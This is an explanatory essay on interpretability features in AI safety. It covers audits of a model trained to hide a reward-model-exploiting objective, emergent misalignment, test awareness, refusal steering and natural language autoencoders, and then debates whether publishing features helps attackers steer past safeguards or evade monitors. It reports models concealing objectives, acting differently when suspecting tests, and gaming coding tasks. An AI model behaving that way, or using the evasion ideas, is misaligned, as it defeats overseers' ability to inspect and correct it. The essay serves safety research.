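According to *AI Safety at the Frontier Paper Highlights March 25* (2025), the researchers first trained the model on synthetic documents about 52 invented biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes with chocolate, and then trained it to exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, which suggests that it had learned the general aim rather than only the 47 behaviors. The researchers also trained it to conceal the objective when questioned, according to VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced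 Claude to become deceptive*.

Four teams then investigated the model without knowing what they were looking for.

| Teams | Access | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Two | Weights, training data and a sparse autoencoder | Quickly found features related to reward-model bias, and from them the objective |
| One | Weights and training data, but no sparse autoencoder | Found the objective by sampling text in ways ordinary users cannot |
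| One | Prompts only | Failed |

Features helped two teams find the objective quickly, but another team found it without them. The fourth team failed and was the only one without access to the weights and training data, so that access may have mattered more than features. Four teams are too few to conclude much more. Researchers who already knew the objective later compared eight techniques and found that feature analysis and searches of the training data worked best.

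The exercise was also unusually favourable to features. *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism* (Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) points out that Anthropic had trained the autoencoder on the same synthetic documents as the model. This made the autoencoder more likely to learn a feature for reward-model bias. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that such an autoencoder may be just a complicated way to search the training data. It repeats the audit with AI agents as auditors and an autoencoder trained only on generic text. The agents found a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for reward-model bias, and the autoencoder did not reliably improve their success rate in any version of the test.

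Sheshadri and colleagues had a more encouraging result with a generic autoencoder. They gave Llama 3.3 70B the same hidden objective and trained it not to confess, so thoroughly that automated questioning almost never exposed the objective. Then they applied Goodfire's published autoencoder, which had not been trained on the synthetic documents, and inspected the 20 features that were most active at the start of the model's replies. One of these was active on the synthetic documents and also when the model quoted a country's population for no reason, wrote unnecessary decimal places, recommended films or urged people to vote.

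In the original Llama model, however, the same feature responded mainly to chemistry and other technical text, so an auditor who trusted a label based on that model would probably have ignored the feature. It became informative only when the researchers looked at what activated it in the altered model, and they don't know whether it would have led a team to the objective.

### Diagnosing emergent misalignment

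Fine-tuning, which is further training on a fairly small set of examples, can change a model's behaviour far beyond the subject of the examples. When researchers fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code, it began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. This is called emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) also produced it by fine-tuning on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. When they asked the model trained on bad car advice for ten ways to make money quickly, its first two suggestions were to rob a bank and start a Ponzi scheme.

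The researchers, who worked at OpenAI, used a sparse autoencoder to find out what the fine-tuning had changed:

1. They trained an autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's middle layer, using text from the model's original training.
2. They gave 44 test questions to the model before and after fine-tuning, and ranked the features by how much their average activation had risen.
3. They steered the original model with each of the top 1,000 features, and kept the ten that caused the most misalignment while leaving no more than 10% of answers incoherent.
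4. They read the texts that most strongly activated those ten.

The feature with the strongest effect responds to quotations from morally dubious characters, and the researchers named it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others respond to sarcasm, including long passages of sarcastic bad advice. These features suggest an explanation for the bank robbery. During its original training, a model learns to imitate many kinds of characters, including villains. Fine-tuning on bad advice strengthens its tendency to imitate the characters who would give such advice, including their other habits.

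Adding the toxic persona direction to the original GPT-4o made it misaligned. That alone proves little about fine-tuning, because the direction was one of ten features the researchers had chosen for this effect. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models reduced their misalignment, which is better evidence. The rise in the feature's activation also separated the misaligned models from the aligned ones without error. Evidence that doesn't depend on the autoencoder comes from OpenAI's o3-mini. After training that rewarded bad answers, it sometimes mentioned in its written reasoning that it was playing a "bad boy" persona.

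The result carries over to other models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) repeated the comparison on four open-weight models. By steering single features, they raised the rate of misaligned answers to as much as 62% in aligned models and brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents from a training collection for text related to these features and kept finding stories about villains and domination, as the persona explanation predicts.

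The most useful finding for developers may be that the feature can give an early warning. Wang and colleagues mixed correct and incorrect training examples in different proportions. Misaligned answers appeared once 25% of the health advice or 75% of the code was bad. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active when 5% of the examples were bad, though the models still scored zero on the misalignment test. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding tasks. That model scored zero on the same test, but other tests showed it had become more deceptive.

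Ordinary training fixed the misalignment without using features. Training on about 120 examples of secure code reduced the insecure-code model's misalignment score to 0.1%, and a similar amount of correct health advice reduced it to 0.5%. The autoencoder helped explain the problem and could help detect it sooner.

Wang and colleagues acknowledge that this was a fairly easy case. They already knew about the misbehaviour, could provoke it with a ready set of questions, and could compare the model before and after a short period of training. They also tried the first part of the search without the test questions, using only activations on the fine-tuning data. The toxic persona feature and three sarcasm features were still among the 100 features whose activation had risen most. But someone who didn't know what was wrong would have to pick these four out of the 100, and would have no test for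 confirming the choice by steering.

No single feature reproduced the full pattern of misbehaviour in any fine-tuned model. Steering with the toxic persona feature produced more illegal recommendations but not more factual errors, while a feature for satire did cause factual errors. A monitor that tracked only the toxic persona feature could therefore miss other kinds of misalignment.

### Testing a model that suspects a test

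A model that recognises a safety test may behave well only for that reason, which would make the result weak evidence of how it will behave in real use. Researchers who can find the features or directions that represent this recognition can suppress them and run the test again. Worse behaviour the second time would suggest that the first result overstated how well the model behaves.

Anthropic took this approach with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 by suppressing features tied to the suspicion of being tested. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind named this work as one of the case studies that influenced Nanda's view of how to do interpretability research.

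Independent evidence suggests that the suspicion affects behaviour. OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, studied reasoning models that often wrote down their suspicions. According to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*, the models took more covert actions when the researchers removed these remarks from the written reasoning, and fewer when they added such remarks. Steering can also act on suspicions that the model never writes down, which editing the text cannot do.

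For Claude Opus 4.6, released in 2026, Anthropic used the difference in activations between a prompt that told the model it was being tested and a matching prompt that did not, rather than sparse autoencoder features. Researchers added or subtracted the resulting vectors at every layer, at strengths up to a tenth of the average activation length in the middle of the model. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues then used a tool that translates activations into English to measure the model's suspicion that it was being tested. In all six evaluations they tried, signs of suspicion increased when the vectors were added and decreased when they were subtracted.

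Later work also revisited nine alignment tests from the original audit of Opus 4.6. In six, the model showed almost no suspicion even without steering, so there was little to suppress. In the other three, stronger suppression steadily reduced it, both in the written reasoning and in the translated activations.

The main weakness is that nobody can observe directly whether a model believes it is in a test. The translation tool and the steering vectors agree, but both could be tracking something related, such as whether a scene looks staged. The vectors may also change more than the suspicion, so worse behavior after suppression could come from a loss of general caution instead. Anthropic chose a steering strength that generally kept the answers coherent, but coherence is a weak check, since Goodfire's pirate gave fluent answers with every fact wrong. A stronger test would compare the result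 with steering in random directions at the same strength.

Developers can avoid some of these problems by making the tests more realistic. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations. For example, a multiple-choice chemistry question became a message from someone trying to identify a compound they had just made in the lab. Measured suspicion fell or stayed the same in all eleven, although some differences were small enough to be chance. Developers can rewrite prompts without reading or editing the model's activations, but some tests are hard to make realistic.

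### Strengthening refusals

Features can also protect a model while people are using it. O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024), in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, tried this on Phi-3 Mini, a small Microsoft model that had already had extensive safety training. They recorded which features were active while the model refused one obviously dangerous request, and found fewer than 100 that were active on at least two tokens. They tested these on 250 varied prompts and chose the one that most consistently increased refusals. They then clamped this feature to 10 or 12 on every prompt and compared the results with those of a simple instruction to consider safety.

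| Measure | No change | Safety instruction | Feature at 10 | Feature at 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 58.3% | 69.5% | 90.7% | 96.0% |
| Safe prompts refused | 6.0% | 18.1% | 40.6% | 68.4% |
| Success of attacks spread over several messages | 55.9% | 29.4% | 42.7% | 32.6% |
| General knowledge test (MMLU) | 68.8% | 68.0% | 58.6% | 36.0% |
| School mathematics test (GSM8K) | 82.5% | 83.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% |

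The feature made the model refuse far more unsafe prompts but did not make it better at telling them from safe ones. Without steering, the refusal rate was 52 percentage points higher for unsafe prompts than for safe ones. With the feature set to 10, the gap was 50 points, and at 12 it was only 28. With the safety instruction, the gap was 51 points. The instruction also stopped more of the attacks spread over several messages and barely lowered the other test scores.

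The lower scores on knowledge and mathematics are harder to explain. The model never refused a question on those tests, so excessive refusal was not the cause. Reconstruction error was not the cause either, because O'Brien and colleagues added it back. They think refusal features may be entangled with general abilities.

The steering method may also be responsible, because clamping a feature to a fixed value changes it most on prompts where steering is least needed. If the feature is already at 8 on a dangerous request, clamping it to 12 adds only 4, but if it is at 0 on an arithmetic problem, clamping adds 12.

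A 2026 method called CC-Delta had better results. It chooses features by comparing the same harmful request with and without a jailbreak, which is extra text meant to get around a model's safeguards. For example, if one prompt asks for a description of a bridge and another asks for the same description in pirate speech, the bridge features are active in both and cancel out, leaving the pirate-speech features. CC-Delta uses statistical tests to find the features that change with the jailbreak, then shifts their strengths while the model runs.

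*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* tests the method on four models and thirteen kinds of attack. The method balanced safety and usefulness as well as or better than defences that steer without a sparse autoencoder. In all four models, it clearly beat the same kind of shift applied directly to activations, especially against attacks unlike those used to choose the features. The autoencoders were ready-made and had been trained for interpretability.

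Several differences could explain why CC-Delta looks so much better than the earlier method. O'Brien and colleagues chose one feature for its effect on refusals, after starting from a single example, and forced it to a fixed high value. CC-Delta uses many paired examples to find what the jailbreak changes, and it bases the shift on the average differences within the pairs. The studies also use different baselines. O'Brien and colleagues compared steering with an unaltered model and found a large drop in performance, while the main comparison for CC-Delta is with other steering methods. A method can outperform other steering methods and still make the model less useful than it was without steering.

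Strengthening refusal may also be the wrong approach if the model is already inclined to answer. *REINS* (Ding, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested earlier feature-based defences on 900 harmful requests disguised as ordinary tasks. Some were too weak to produce refusals. Others seemed to make the model safer only because its output became incoherent, and a judge doesn't count gibberish as harmful. The paper's own method suppresses the features that support the harmful answer, strengthens refusal features for the first part of the reply, and can leave the model unchanged on prompts that appear safe. It produced many more proper refusals and largely preserved the model's general ability.

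A drawback of this selectivity is that the method must first let the model begin an answer without steering to find out which features to suppress. The tests also covered only two small Qwen models, with 2 and 4 billion parameters. Still, the result supports the idea that the large loss of performance O'Brien and colleagues found comes partly from steering one feature on every prompt, and isn't an unavoidable result of using features.

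### Natural language autoencoders

Anthropic's newer tool, the natural language autoencoder, describes an activation in ordinary English instead of splitting it into features. It consists of two modified copies of the language model. One, the verbalizer, receives an activation and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The other, the reconstructor, receives only the description and tries to reproduce the activation. Training rewards the pair for making this quantity small:

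loss = average of |x − R(t)|²

where x is the activation, t is the description, and R(t) is the reconstructor's attempt. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts the contrast with sparse autoencoders simply: English replaces the learned dictionary, so nobody has to label the units afterwards.

This formula doesn't require the description to be readable or true. The researchers therefore started both copies on summaries written by another Claude model, so that the verbalizer would begin with normal prose.

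In the repeat of the hidden-objective audit, agents with a natural language autoencoder but no access to the training data uncovered the motive 12% to 15% of the time. Without the autoencoder, they succeeded less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools, according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026). In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe, then found this described in the autoencoder's output as a known bias of reward models.

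This is an advantage over features, but most of the audits still failed. The result also depended on the layer: the output of a tool trained on a later layer mentioned individual biases but not reward models. When the agents could search only the original training documents, which included the synthetic ones, a plain text search worked well and the new tool added nothing.

The tool has also helped researchers diagnose faults. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian. The tool's descriptions showed that the model was treating the user as a native Russian speaker long before it replied. This led researchers to find training examples in which someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. The descriptions also suggest that models suspect they are being tested more often than they admit. Anthropic found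 signs of this suspicion on 26% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of ordinary conversations.

The biggest weakness is that the descriptions contain invented details. The Decoder reports that general themes are right about 64% of the time and specific details only 24%. These figures cover claims about the text, which anyone can check, but claims about what the model is thinking could be just as unreliable and are harder to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore look for themes that recur across several tokens and confirm them by other means.

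A good reconstruction does not show that a description is accurate, because a description can identify an activation without revealing its properties, just as a serial number identifies a car without revealing its colour. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which descriptions from a similar tool picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, yet ordinary probes were better at classifying the same activations.

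The two copies could develop a private code. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) found that they consistently did so in an artificial test with known answers, using false statements that the reconstructor relied on. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found little sign of this in Claude, since paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French made the reconstructions only slightly worse. However, they expect that enough further training would eventually produce such a code.

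The cost also limits where defenders can use the tool:

| Tool | Does someone have to choose the concept first? | Work for each activation | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Yes | One dot product | Misses any concept it wasn't trained to detect |
| Sparse autoencoder | No | One pass through a small network | Missing or badly labelled features |
| Natural language autoencoder | No | About 500 tokens of generated text | Plausible but false details |

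The verbalizer would have to write about 5 million tokens to describe every token of a 10,000-token conversation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues consider it impractical to use this method on much longer conversations or to monitor all of a model's training.

Features are still useful for checking what the descriptions suggest. In one case, researchers gave Opus 4.6 a calculation whose answer was 491 and a rigged tool that returned 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer before using the tool. The researchers then traced how sparse autoencoder features influenced the reply. They found that a feature for numbers ending in 91, active since the model first read the question, had outweighed one for numbers ending in 92.

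In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team announced that it had moved away from trying to explain models completely and toward safety work that could be useful within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the work is urgent partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.

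Anthropic now uses tools that translate activations into text in its production monitors. Lindsey writes that these tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. For now they supplement monitors that read a model's outputs and written reasoning, even though Lindsey's team expects those monitors to miss more as models improve.

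## The argument that the same knowledge helps attackers

Researchers publish much of what they learn about features, and people who want to get past a model's safeguards can read it too. Whether this makes publication harmful depends on five premises:

1. Some features cause behaviour that matters for safety.
2. People can reverse an intervention that makes a model safer, and so make it less safe.
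3. The knowledge reaches people who can act on it.
4. It lets them do something that they could not already do as easily.
5. Defenders do not gain more from it than attackers do.

If any of the first four is false, publication gives attackers little or nothing. The last determines whether publication helps attackers more than defenders. The answers depend on the model, who has access to it and what researchers publish.

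### Features that override safety training

The best-known demonstration involves Claude 3 Sonnet, which normally refuses to write scam emails. When researchers asked for one while activating a feature that responds to such emails strongly enough, the model wrote it. Anthropic acknowledged that this overcame the model's harmlessness training.

Anthropic presumes that the feature normally helps Claude recognise scam emails and warn people not to reply. If so, the same feature supports a protective behaviour and a harmful one. A developer who deleted it to stop the model from writing scams might also make it worse at spotting them.

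An attacker cares only about the output, so it doesn't matter that the feature never reaches such a strength in ordinary use. Side effects are a better reason to doubt how useful steering is to an attacker. Strong steering made Llama 3.3 70B get every fact about a galaxy wrong while it talked fluently like a pirate. A steered model might still write a usable scam email, which has to be persuasive rather than accurate, but technical instructions with that many errors would be much less useful. Anthropic gave no success rate for its scam email demonstration, so the demonstration shows that a feature can override safety training but not how reliably.

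A feature's label is an uncertain guide to whether it has this kind of influence. In an experiment that steered a model towards safer answers, Morise examined the ten most influential features. Four were active on text about dangerous subjects or on phrases that accept or refuse a request. The other six were active on ordinary conversational phrases, such as "It's important" and "Thank you for sharing". Someone trying to strengthen or weaken the safeguard would have missed most of the ten if they had searched a published dictionary only for labels about harm or refusal.

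Anthropic points out that its research added no capabilities to the model. Steering can only bring out what the model has already learned. The harm from bypassing a safeguard therefore depends on what the model can do. An equally effective bypass can do more harm in a later, more capable model.

### Reversing a helpful intervention

People who develop steering methods now warn that the methods can be reversed. To reduce the risk, Morise recommends additional safeguards that check the model's output after generation. Barez and colleagues call interpretability techniques "inherently dual-use" and apply the point beyond steering. Knowledge editing, for example, changes a fact stored in a model's parameters. A developer could use it to correct the year a bridge opened, and someone else could use it to insert the wrong year.

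Reversing a useful direction may have an unexpected effect, as when Gemma 2 2B began to speak as "we". A published intervention therefore gives an attacker a promising direction to test, but reversing it may not work. This uncertainty is a fairly weak objection to the argument that publication helps attackers, since anyone with full access to the model can run the test.

A better objection is that many defensive uses of interpretability can't be turned into attacks. For example, an attacker gains almost nothing from learning which training examples made Claude answer English questions in Russian. Monitors can't be turned into attacks either, although attackers can try to evade them.

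Some diagnoses produce a direction that others could misuse, such as the toxic persona feature in GPT-4o. Still, reversal is a smaller concern for diagnosis than for steering.

### Who can act on the knowledge

Altering a model's activations requires access to its internals. Avoiding a monitor may require only a prompt.

| Access | Altering activations | Avoiding a known monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts only | Impossible | Possible in principle, through the choice of words |
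| Steering interface | Possible for the features on offer | Easier if the interface also shows which features are active |
| Full weights | Possible without restriction | Unnecessary on a private copy, where the user need not run a monitor |

Anthropic has pointed out that ordinary users of Claude cannot activate the scam-email feature. Its direction would not work in another company's model either, because each model has its own activation space. A published direction for a closed model could be used mainly by the developer's own staff and anyone who breaks into the developer's systems.

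Anyone who downloads an open-weight model can apply a published direction to it, and the developer cannot see or stop this.

This distinction between closed and open-weight models matters less when attackers are trying to evade a monitor. Barez and colleagues warn that if developers monitor a model with publicly known features, attackers may construct inputs that do not activate those features. The *Report on NSF Workshop on Science of Safe AI* (2025) raises a similar concern about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text that a model will read. Knowing which internal processes an input activates could help the attacker aim those instructions more precisely. The report adds that the same understanding may help defenders, and that findings from one model or task may not carry over to others.

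*Dissecting the Black Box* (2026) applies the argument to models that look for security flaws in code. Someone who knows which patterns such a model relies on could try to write flawed code that it overlooks. The paper still concludes that the benefits of transparency outweigh this risk for such tools, because users need to know when and why the tools fail. It recommends that developers use the findings to test their systems and keep watching for attempts at evasion.

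These are warnings rather than measurements, but some experimental evidence supports them. Researchers at Anthropic inspected a feature and found that classifiers of harmful text had learned an accidental pattern from their training data. The researchers then used that pattern to mislead the classifiers. One classifier used features and another used ordinary activations, so avoiding features would not have protected the developer. The discovery was also useful for defence because it revealed the flaw in the training data.

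An attacker who can only send prompts faces two difficulties. They can't see how strongly a feature activates, so they must guess from the system's visible behavior. Their request must also stay clear enough for the model to answer. Suppose a monitor is built to detect conversations about the Golden Gate Bridge, and a user asks about "the long orange structure at the entrance to the bay". If the model interprets the phrase correctly, its activations probably represent the bridge somewhere, and a sensitive monitor could still detect it. A monitor that relies on one feature might miss it, because a feature can stay inactive when its concept is present.

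Evasion is a more serious problem when a company runs an open-weight model behind a monitor built from published features. Attackers can study both the model and the features on their own computers before they use the service. Barez and colleagues recommend that developers test safeguards against adversaries who know everything about them. A monitor that passes such a test does not need to be secret. Barez and colleagues also recommend combining several safeguards that work in different ways.

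### What the knowledge adds to existing methods

When Anthropic announced its results in 2024, it addressed the worry about misuse by saying that researchers had already demonstrated much simpler ways for someone with a model's weights to remove its safeguards. This is a claim about marginal risk, the harm a release makes possible beyond what people could already do.

Combined with the limits on access, the reply is strong, because only people with the weights can apply a direction, and they don't need one. But it doesn't cover avoiding monitors, which may not require the weights. It also depends on the assumption that a new method adds little if an older one can achieve the same result.

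*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reports that one direction governs refusal in each of 13 open chat models, the largest with 72 billion parameters. People outside the research group have since used this finding widely on open-weight models, which puts in doubt the assumption that the existence of other methods removes the demand for this one. Evidently, ease of use matters as well as what is possible in principle.

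Wide use does not measure harm, however, because some users would otherwise have used an older method, and many may have had harmless reasons for wanting a model that refuses less. The finding also did not depend on a sparse autoencoder. It is good evidence that knowing a direction can help outsiders, but much weaker evidence that publishing a dictionary of features would add to the risk.

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) argue that how much a publication helps attackers depends on whether they would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether they can use it. Publication makes the most difference to attackers of intermediate ability, whom Shevlane and Dafoe place in a "Goldilocks zone", because the most capable could make the discovery themselves and the least capable can't apply it.

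Suppose a developer trains an open-weight model never to talk like a pirate, and 10,000 people want a version that does. Of these, 100 could remove the restriction without help, another 2,000 could do it with a published direction and instructions, and the other 7,900 could only download a model that someone else had already modified.

If nobody shares an altered copy, publication raises the number of people with a pirate model from 100 to 2,100. But if one of the hundred experts would have shared a copy anyway, all 10,000 people can have one with or without publication, which then only saves some time and effort.

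The second case is probably closer to the truth for popular open-weight models, since one willing expert is enough to alter them. Publication may matter more for obscure models that no expert has bothered to alter, and in the first days after a model's release. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that publishing ready-made code mainly helps less capable people, because experts can often reconstruct it from the paper. Similarly, a dictionary with searchable labels would help people who can run a model but could not train an autoencoder for it.

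Shevlane and Dafoe also reject a common version of the marginal-risk reply, that a researcher may as well publish because another group soon will. If every group reasons this way, they all publish, even if each would prefer that nobody did. Shevlane and Dafoe suggest that researchers ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Their objection does not apply to knowledge that attackers already have or could easily discover.

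### Random directions

Someone who can already alter a model's activations may be able to do some damage without knowing what any direction means, which would make knowledge of features less valuable to attackers. *The Rogue Scalpel* found that even steering in random directions can weaken a model's safeguards, and that steering with harmless-looking autoencoder features can do so to a comparable degree.

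This lowers the value of feature labels, but probably not to zero. Knowledge of features is least useful to an attacker who needs only an occasional failure of the safeguards. One who wants a dependable result, a particular change, or a model that still works well afterwards has reason to prefer a direction chosen for its effect. The choice can matter for harmless behaviour too. The three features that put meaningless codes into Qwen3-1.7B's recipes did so far more often than random directions did.

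The result may matter more to defenders than to attackers. A developer who steers a model towards a friendlier tone could accidentally weaken its refusals, and would need to repeat the safety tests with the steering on. An operator also can't make a steering interface safe just by removing the features with alarming labels, because the remaining features may affect the safeguards too.

### The case for a defender's advantage

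Even if publication helps attackers, it may help defenders more. Marius Hobbhahn, an AI safety researcher who later co-founded Apollo Research, argued this in *The Defender's Advantage of Interpretability* with an analogy from biology. Making a virus more dangerous in order to study it creates a definite threat in return for an uncertain defence, while a vaccine against a whole family of viruses protects people without creating a new threat. Hobbhahn argues that much interpretability research is more like the vaccine.

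In Hobbhahn's argument, "offence" means faster progress in AI capabilities, which is the acceleration risk. The five premises are about misuse, so Hobbhahn's six reasons need a separate check. The right-hand column below is an inference and not part of the original argument.

| Hobbhahn's reason | Does it also apply to misuse? |
|---|---|
| A new tool helps safety work at once, but improving a model takes further work | Often not, since an attacker may also be able to use a published direction at once |
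| Interpretability tools don't require new capabilities | Partly, although attackers can bring out capabilities that safeguards were holding back |
| Developers can use the tools before deployment | Yes, because they can find and repair faults before attackers have access |
| The tools work on many kinds of neural network | It helps both sides |
| Developers might eventually be able to interpret a new model very quickly | Yes, if this becomes possible, which Hobbhahn doubts will happen soon |
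| Safety requires understanding, while capabilities can advance by trial and error | Partly, since attackers can also use trial and error, but so can defenders for some tasks |

The developer's head start is the most convincing of these reasons. A company can examine a model for months before outsiders have access. How much this helps depends on how well the company uses that time, and it helps less if the important discoveries come after release.

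Hobbhahn also makes an exception, arguing that understanding one specific phenomenon very well might give defenders almost no advantage, while general methods give them a clearer one. By this standard, a better way to train sparse autoencoders is easier to justify than a detailed account of how one released model refuses requests.

The usual objection is that the same knowledge helps both defenders and attackers. Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan accepted much of this in a later post, *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research*. They think a tool's effect on capabilities is probably proportional to its usefulness for safety, because both come from better insight into the model. Interpretability had contributed very little to capabilities by then, but they warn that this may only be because it lagged far behind the most advanced models.

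One commenter took the objection further, arguing that a tool would probably also help people build stronger systems if it could explain the move choices of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, well enough for a person to write the same program by hand. A tool that couldn't explain anything like that much would be safe to publish but of little use for safety. On this view, researchers can't publish only the insights that favour defence, because they often won't know which those are until years later.

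Others in the discussion disagreed. Neel Nanda argued that interpretability had so far done little for either safety or capabilities, but that successful work would still do much more for safety than most capabilities research does. Stephen Casper, who studies AI auditing, noted that many techniques for making models easier to interpret also make them perform worse. This is evidence that those techniques do not accelerate capabilities, but it does not apply to a sparse autoencoder trained on a finished model, because training one leaves the model's performance unchanged.

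A more accurate dictionary would help both attackers and defenders, so it is plausible that both sides gain together in the case of misuse too. But the same knowledge may not help them equally, since the outcome depends largely on whether defenders can repair the weaknesses it exposes.

### Repairs and released weights

Shevlane and Dafoe use computer security to explain when disclosure favours defence. A software company can often fix a flaw within weeks, and the fix usually removes it completely and reaches users through an automatic update. There are also so many flaws that attackers are likely to find some without help. Under these conditions, it makes sense for researchers to tell the company first and the public later.

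In 2003, a researcher showed how someone with an ordinary key to a building could work out the master key that opened every door. The only complete remedy was to stop using master keys, and owners would have had to replace their locks one building at a time. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible for publishing the flaw.

If researchers discover a weakness in a model that runs only on its developer's servers, the developer can retrain the model or add a monitor, and the change reaches every user. Retraining may not remove the weakness completely, particularly if it comes from the way developers train all their models to refuse harmful requests. But the developer can keep trying, and can block some attacks in the meantime.

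An open-weight model is more like the locks, because the developer can't recall the weights and a weakness found after release remains in every existing copy. The model is also harder to fix in one respect. A building's owner wants the better lock, but the person who holds a copy of a model may be the one the safeguard was supposed to stop, and that person has no reason to install an update.

Disclosure can still help with later models. Developers can fix a published weakness before the next release, and companies that use the current model learn not to rely on its built-in refusals. But attackers can use the knowledge on copies that already exist, while much of the benefit comes only with future models. Whether the benefit outweighs the harm depends partly on how dangerous the existing model is. Publishing a weakness in a small, old model could teach developers a good deal while giving attackers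 access to very little.

Attackers can also use a monitor to improve their attacks. Shevlane and Dafoe describe an experiment with Grover, an AI system that wrote fake news articles. When its developers used a detector to filter out the articles it recognised, the remaining ones were harder to detect. The detector performed well again only after the developers trained it on many of these harder examples. A published feature-based monitor could become less useful in the same way, and its owner would have to keep updating it.

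Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing research does more harm than good in a significant fraction of AI cases, and more often than in computer security. This judgement does not transfer directly to interpretable features. They wrote in 2020, when the main worries included fake text and cloned voices, and they argued that society is hard to "patch" because people can't easily stop trusting, say, a familiar voice on the telephone. A developer can change a hosted model much more easily. The comparison with computer security is most worrying for open-weight models, because the developer can't change the copies people have already downloaded.

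### Known targets and unknown faults

Sparse autoencoders may favour defenders. Peng and colleagues argue that they are better for discovering unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. Attackers usually know what they want, such as an answer that the model refuses to give, while auditors often don't know what is wrong with a model, or whether anything is. If Peng and colleagues are right, a dictionary of features should be more useful to auditors than to attackers, who could often use simpler methods. This reasoning does not apply to every kind of interpretability.

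This is an inference from separate studies, none of which compared attackers with auditors. The evidence about known concepts fits it fairly well. In *AxBench*, prompts and labelled examples steered models better than autoencoder features did, and researchers found the refusal direction without an autoencoder. Peng and colleagues also list disappointing results from using autoencoders to make a model forget hazardous biology. That task also involves a known concept, so the same weakness limits some defensive uses.

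The asymmetry may not be large. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that newer studies report better results for autoencoders on known concepts, especially when cost is considered. An attacker with little money might care more about cost than about getting the best result. Features can also help when examples are scarce. In a few trials on Claude 3 Sonnet, researchers at Anthropic built directions from only a handful of examples, and most failed to steer the model as intended, even where a feature succeeded.

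Attackers, too, may know what behaviour they want but not which part of the model prevents it or where a monitor has gaps. Most of the influential features in Morise's safety experiment had no obvious connection with safety, so attackers and defenders alike would be unlikely to think of such features in advance and would have to discover them.

The benefit to auditors is also uncertain in practice, because an autoencoder trained on generic text did not reliably help researchers who repeated the Claude audit.

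Researchers could use harmless behaviours to test whether a labelled dictionary helps auditors more than attackers. They could train one model never to mention bridges and another to secretly prefer recipes with chocolate. Participants acting as attackers would try to remove the bridge rule, while those acting as auditors would look for the hidden preference without being told what it was. Half of each group would get a labelled dictionary. If the dictionary raised the auditors' success rate from 20% to 50% and the attackers' from 80% to 85%, it would favour the auditors even though it helped both. Without such a test, the asymmetry between auditors and attackers is a reasonable but inconclusive argument that dictionaries are less dangerous than they first appear.

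### Models that adapt to published tools

The attacker could also be the model itself. Barez and colleagues raise the concern that if developers deploy interpretability tools or publish them online, sufficiently capable models may learn to represent information in ways that resist analysis. For example, a model might spread a computation across many components, or mix the relevant information with other information so that no feature shows it clearly.

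They compare this with models that recognise safety tests, and warn of an arms race in which better tools give models a reason to become harder to inspect. A commenter on Hobbhahn's post had made a related argument years earlier. The commenter wrote that because developers train models on internet text, people should assume in the worst case that an advanced AI already knows how any published tool works and what the tool's users expect to see.

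Neither source shows that this has happened. A model can read how a sparse autoencoder works and still be unable to defeat it, because the model's parameters change through training and it may have no direct way to rearrange them. It would have to control its activations deliberately while it runs, or influence its own training.

A model could also learn to evade the tool through training, even if it has never read about it. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever its flattery feature is active. The model might learn to flatter less, or to flatter in a way that does not activate the feature, and either change would reduce the penalty. Keeping the tool secret would not prevent this, because the penalty itself provides information about what the tool detects. A developer who only observes the feature, without training the model on the result, creates much less pressure towards evasion.

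That complicates one of the advantages Hobbhahn claimed for defenders, that they can use interpretability during training to catch dangerous behaviour as it forms. They can, but if they then train the behaviour away and check the result with the same features, they may no longer be able to tell whether the behaviour is gone or the tool just no longer detects it. Checking with a different method, or with features that were not used in the training, would give them better evidence.

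## What to publish and what to withhold

Researchers who find features in a model can publish a paper, the feature labels, the dictionary, a steering interface or their training code, and the model's developer can release the weights. Each release helps different people, and withholding one achieves little if the others can substitute for it.

### What each release adds

The table shows what each release adds for someone who already has the level of access at the top of the column. Defenders include outside auditors as well as developers. The entries follow from how the tools work and are not measurements.

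| Release | For | Prompts only | Steering interface | Full weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper | Defender | Ideas for test prompts | Ideas for features to examine | A method to repeat and check |
| | Attacker | Hints about what a monitor detects | Ideas for features to change | A method, and sometimes a direction |
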